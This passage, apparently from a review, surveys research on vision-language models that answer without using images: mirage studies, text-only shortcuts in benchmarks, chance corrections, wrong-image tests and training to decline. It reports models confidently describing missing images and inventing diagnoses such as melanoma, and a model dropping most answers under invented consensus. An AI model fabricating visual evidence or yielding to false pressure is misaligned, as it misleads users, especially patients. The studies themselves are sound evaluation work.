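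Later evidence suggests that even 8/255 is not always safe. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network that correctly classified 73.71% of attacked CIFAR-10 test images, a record at the time. Three people and GPT-4, a large general-purpose AI model, then tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid.

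If people correctly classified every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. The researchers had separately estimated, from how accuracy grew with larger networks and more data, that robustness to this attack would level off near 90% regardless of computing power. The two figures agree closely, but this could be partly luck because each rests on strong assumptions. The three people tested were members of the research team. They also made mistakes on the original images, because CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, but their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions.

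Only some of the 727 images are relevant to excessive invariance. In 39% of them, or about 280 images (nearly 3% of the test set), most of the people and the network made the same wrong choice, for instance because the attack had made a horse look like another animal. The benchmark marked the network's answer as an error even though it matched what people saw. A network that kept the original label on these images would have scored higher by being excessively invariant. The other invalid images showed no clear object, so keeping their original labels would not count as excessive invariance under Tramèr and colleagues' stricter definition.

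Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. But the attack tailors its changes to the network under test, so a list of invalid images made with one network may not apply to another. The researchers cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks misled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so the number of invalid images could grow as networks improve. They also suggest designing attacks that cannot change the correct label, which would again require a way to tell when a change has altered what people see.

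## Vision-language models that answer without the image

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text, usually a question, and replies in words. If the wording of a question is enough to predict the answer, it can work much like the planted pixel in a CIFAR-10 photograph, and a model can do well on a test of vision without using the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) examined this by leaving the picture out.

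### Pictures that were never there

The researchers wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, asking, for example, what number a licence plate shows or what tissue is on a microscope slide. They sent the questions without any images to several leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 judged the responses. A response counted as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

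Every model produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. A common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. The invented details were often specific. Gemini-3-Pro read out a Texas licence plate. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were asked about the same missing slide, and GPT-5 described kidney tissue while Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

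In a medical test, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases were much more common overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Because the prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, the result is most relevant to software that loses a file before it reaches the model. In ordinary chat interfaces, the models detected a missing image more often.

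### Accuracy with and without the image

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. They left the instructions unchanged, so the models were still told to use the image. Their "mirage score" is accuracy without the images divided by accuracy with them. Each model's average score was 70–80%. Average scores for the benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

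We can work out the figures for GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks from the published counts:

| Benchmark | Without images | With images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects) | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% |

According to the paper, accuracy without images was always higher than the gain from adding them, but its figures for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA contradict this. The model scored 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. The paper may list the models in the wrong order here, so the figures for individual models are less certain than the averages.

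### Why GPT-5.1 did worse when told to guess

Benchmark builders often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with asking the question without the image and not mentioning that it was missing. For the guessing test, they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess from its knowledge, with a reason. Accuracy was lower with this prompt on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

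The researchers suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the obvious clues in the question when told to guess, but otherwise behaves as if it had an image and describes one based on less obvious patterns in the question and the benchmark. If so, tests that tell a model to guess underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, describe a way in which this could work. They assume that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images v that usually go with such a question:

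p(answer | question, no image) = sum over v of p(answer | question, v) × p(v | question).

If both probabilities on the right were accurate, the formula would give the best possible prediction from the text alone, so imagining an image need not lead to a bad answer. The formula could also explain why the models diagnose disease so often, because medical images tend to be collected when they show something noteworthy.

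The experiment doesn't establish that there are two modes. The added instruction also told GPT-5.1 to rely on its knowledge and explain its choice, and either request could have affected accuracy. The researchers tested only one model this way, and they acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference. *Mirage Probes* (2026) tested whether mirage behaviour could be predicted from the activations of two models while the image was present. Linear classifiers trained on one set of activations predicted it with up to 75% accuracy for one model and 72% for the other. The activations therefore contain some information about the tendency, but this doesn't explain why accuracy dropped when GPT-5.1 was told to guess.

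### Knowledge and regularities in the text

Other researchers have measured high accuracy without images. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, gave five models only the text of each question, eight times. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the academic benchmark that MMMU-Pro is based on. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without images.

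A model might answer correctly without the image because it knows the subject, or because the benchmark's questions and answers follow a pattern. To separate the two, Brown and colleagues divided the benchmark's questions into five parts, trained the text-only model Qwen2-7B on the questions and answers in four of them, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until every part had served as the test. Any improvement over the same model before this training measures what it could learn from the benchmark's text.

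| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (spatial and other visual questions) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The score is the average probability of the correct option or, for numerical questions, a measure of how close the answer was. Some of the patterns are easy to see. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that include one. The model learned almost nothing about MMMU from training, so GPT-4o's success there probably comes mostly from knowledge.

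Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. Without seeing any X-rays, the model did better on a held-out test than all the leading models they compared it with, and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. This exposes a flaw in the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the leading models, which had not been trained this way, ignored the X-rays.

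The answer options can also contain clues to the correct answer. Pokrywka, Grzybowski and Lasik (2026), in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, removed both the image and the question from Polish medical exams, and models still chose the correct answer more often than chance.

Some vision-language models score poorly without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested six smaller models on questions about 540 images taken from existing benchmarks. The models answered 40–69% of the original questions correctly with the image but only 5–9% without it. When they had another model rewrite the questions to depend more on the image, accuracy without it was similarly low.

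Brown and colleagues recount that early work on visual question answering already reported how well a system did from the question alone. Researchers found the same problem in text-only tasks such as natural language inference, where a system has to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Classifiers given only the hypothesis did much better than always choosing the most common label.

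### Correcting for chance

Some correct answers without an image are just luck. The effect is largest when researchers count a question as answerable if any one of several models gets it right. Asadi and colleagues use this rule to clean benchmarks. If five models guess independently among four options, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (3/4)⁵ = 76%.

Ahmed and colleagues applied the rule to five models and 2,280 multiple-choice questions with two to ten options. It flagged 61.0% of the questions as answerable without the image, but it would have flagged 69.9% if the models had guessed at random. The observed figure can be lower because the models sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing, and because different models often make the same mistakes. For yes/no questions, the rule flagged 86.2%, compared with 96.9% expected from guessing. Neither the 61.0% nor the 86.2% is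 good evidence that the questions can be answered from the text. Among other open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely, the rule flagged 17.5%.

But the models weren't just guessing. The next table gives average results for the five models on six of the ten benchmarks. Accuracy covers only questions that a model answered both with and without the image.

| Benchmark | Declined without image | Correct without image | Correct with image |
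|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 0% | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 3% | 41% | 43% |
| ReXVQA | 13% | 61% | 74% |
| VQA-RAD (chest X-rays) | 36% | 31% | 67% |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 49% | 9% | 84% |
| DocVQA (documents) | 43% | 12% | 89% |

The first three benchmarks are multiple choice, and guessing would score about 20–25% on them. Without images, the models scored much higher than chance, and on the first two benchmarks, adding the images barely improved their scores. The models were much more likely to decline to answer when the answer was text they would have had to read in the image.

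A mirage score also gives credit for luck. On a yes/no benchmark, a model that scores 80% with images and tosses a coin without them gets a mirage score of 62.5%. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the chance level c first:

corrected score = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c).

One of their models had almost the same uncorrected scores on two benchmarks, 0.83 on BLINK and 0.85 on MathVerse. After correction, the scores were 0.27 and 0.66, so the model depended much more on the images in BLINK. The same correction lowers GPT-5.1's scores in the earlier table from 71%, 67% and 63% to about 57%, 52% and 45%.

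Repeated trials can also separate luck from a real pattern. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested a model on about 12,000 legal questions, showing it only the four answer options, in eight different orders. The model chose correctly all eight times for 1,419 questions, compared with the 0.2 expected by chance.

### Right image, no image, wrong image

Even when luck can't explain the result, a model that answers without an image may still use one when it has it. Someone asked for the colour of a lemon can answer "yellow" without a picture but would notice if the lemon in the picture were green. Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim models never use images. A third condition, in which the question comes with the wrong image, helps to distinguish the possibilities. These are invented scores for three models, marked against the answer for the right image:

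| What the model does | Right image | No image | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every image | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Uses any image it receives | 80% | 60% | below 60% |
| Uses an image only if it fits the question | 80% | 60% | 60% |

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *EngIntervene*, ran all three conditions on a benchmark of engineering drawings, diagrams and photographs. Its four tasks are to identify parts, explain how a system works, diagnose faults and judge proposed changes. The wrong images came from other questions on the same task and in the same branch of engineering. The table shows average scores over the four tasks:

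| Model | Right image | No image | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.4 | 37.6 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.3 | 35.7 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 49.5 | 36.2 | 29.3 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 48.0 | 38.6 | 18.5 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 39.2 | 31.4 | 27.7 |

All five models kept more than 70% of their score without the image, much like the models that Asadi and colleagues tested. But a wrong image lowered the score further in every case, so none of the models was ignoring images. The clearest example is Gemma's score on proposed design changes, which was 51.3 with either the right image or no image, but 26.9 with a wrong one.

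Part of the drop comes from how answers were scored. In the three open-ended tasks, a model could lose points for describing parts that were in the wrong image but not in the right one. The part-identification task was multiple choice and had no such penalty. Its average score fell only from 37.7% without an image to 34.0% with a wrong one, and MiMo's score rose slightly.

Giving a model the correct image can also lower its score. *PragMatch* (2026) tests whether models can tell a deliberate clash between picture and text from a simple mismatch, and all but one of the models did better with the text alone. InternVL2.5-8B scored 47.1 on one measure without the image and 7.4 with it. *PragMatch* interprets this as a sign that text drives the predictions, but the drop of about 40 points also shows that the image had a large effect on the answers, though it made them worse.

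The most direct test for excessive invariance is to ask one question about two images with opposite correct answers. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) does this with two answer options. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text gets exactly one image in each pair right, so it scores 50%. Four models did this when the images were withheld. With the images, Qwen2, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored between 30 and 36 points higher, but LLaVA gained only 3.7 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Only LLaVA might have been ignoring the images, though it could also have responded to them and misread them.

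Lan and Walter (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, removed a large part of the image information from several models, and accuracy on a common benchmark barely fell. They found that the models did use the images, but that internal support for the correct answer could weaken without changing the final answer. In the terms used for image classifiers, such a model's decision is invariant but its logits are not.

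Users can't tell whether a model used the image from how firmly it sticks to its answer. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a model answered 60 Italian medical exam questions, and researchers then challenged it with an invented consensus against its answers. The model gave up 94.4% of its answers when it had the real image and 98.1% when it had a blank one, a difference too small to be informative.

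### Removing questions that need no image

One remedy is to clean the benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 23% to 26% of the questions in each of MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Lucky guesses account for much of the loss, since three models guessing at random among five options would remove 49% of the questions.

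On the MicroVQA questions left after cleaning, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The cleaning kept only questions that the model got wrong without the image, so a model that often gave the same answer with and without the image would get a score like this. Very difficult questions or errors in the answer key could have the same effect. Asadi and colleagues warn that the new scores are useful only for comparing the models involved in the cleaning.

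Yuan and colleagues used a stricter rule to reduce the effect of lucky guesses. They removed a question if average accuracy on it, over five models and eight attempts, was above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. This still removed 40.7% of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks.

Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench, using filters that targeted its predictable answers. They then tested a video model that they had trained on similar questions:

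| Version of VSI-Bench | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Filtered | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4, so the improvement came from the choice of questions. After filtering, the score without video is still higher than the 20.3 the model reached before the extra training, so the filters evidently missed some of the patterns it had learned.

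### Training models to decline

A cleaner benchmark measures a model better but doesn't change it. Ahmed and colleagues trace the fault to the cross-entropy loss, as Jacobsen and colleagues did for image classifiers. They prove that the best model that ignores images has a loss only slightly above that of the best model overall, if the question already predicts the answer well:

difference in loss = information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known.

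If the image always determines the answer to a yes/no question, but the text alone already makes one answer 90% likely, using the image lowers the average loss by 0.47 bits. If the text makes one answer 99% likely, the reduction is just 0.08 bits, so training only weakly favours using the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't specify how a model should respond to them.

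Ahmed and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. They first train the part of the model that passes on image information, so that it matches questions with their correct images. They then train the model on each question four times, using the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind, and a wrong image of a different kind. The model should answer when it has the correct image and decline otherwise.

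They tried this on ten models, some of them more than once. The share of blank and wrong images that led to a mirage fell from between 45.0% and 88.2% to between 2.9% and 18.1%. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, show where the problem remained:

| Image | Mirages before | Mirages after |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
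| Wrong, same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |

A chest X-ray of the wrong patient is much harder to detect than a blank image. The model also declined to answer more often when the image was correct, in 14.8% of cases instead of 2.6%. In the worst run, InternVL3-8B declined on 44.3% of correct images, and its accuracy on correct images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

The counterfactual images were essential. Training on correct images alone raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 96.4%. Adding only blank images eliminated mirages on blank images but left the rate on wrong images at 91.6%. Teaching the model to decline unanswerable questions about correct images also did little, leaving the mirage rate at 77.3%. Learning when to decline did not make the model better at interpreting images. Its accuracy on HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test dependence on the image, was 56.2% before training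 and 56.7% after.

### Rewarding answers that need the image

Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, could teach a model to use images better. Singla and colleagues report that it improved a small model on all four kinds of rewritten question in their benchmark, and on new images. But Ye and colleagues found that such gains don't have to come from learning to use images better. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on geometry problems with every image replaced by a plain grey one. When tested with real images, it had still improved about half as much as a model trained with real images. A model with 7 billion weights improved 78% as much.

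Longer training with real images weakened one visual skill. Over 400 steps, the smaller model's accuracy on geometry problems rose from 17.5% to about 44–45% in two runs, but its score for finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinates fell from 45.5% to about 41%. That score counted only pairs of plots with different correct answers, and the model had to get both plots right.

Ye and colleagues then made a task that can't be solved from the text alone. Each plot shows labelled points, and a typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest one. A second version of the plot moves that point sideways, which changes the answer. After training on plots with 8 and 12 points, the larger model's accuracy on plots with 20 points rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Its accuracy fell to zero when the researchers replaced the test images with grey ones. Training with grey images produced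 essentially no gain, even in tests with real images.

The improvement carried over to questions that named the point, where accuracy rose from 62% to 95%, and to similar tasks that the researchers had not built. The gain depended on the model having to find the answer in the image. When the researchers added a caption that gave the answer but kept the images and reward the same, the gain shrank by nearly two thirds.
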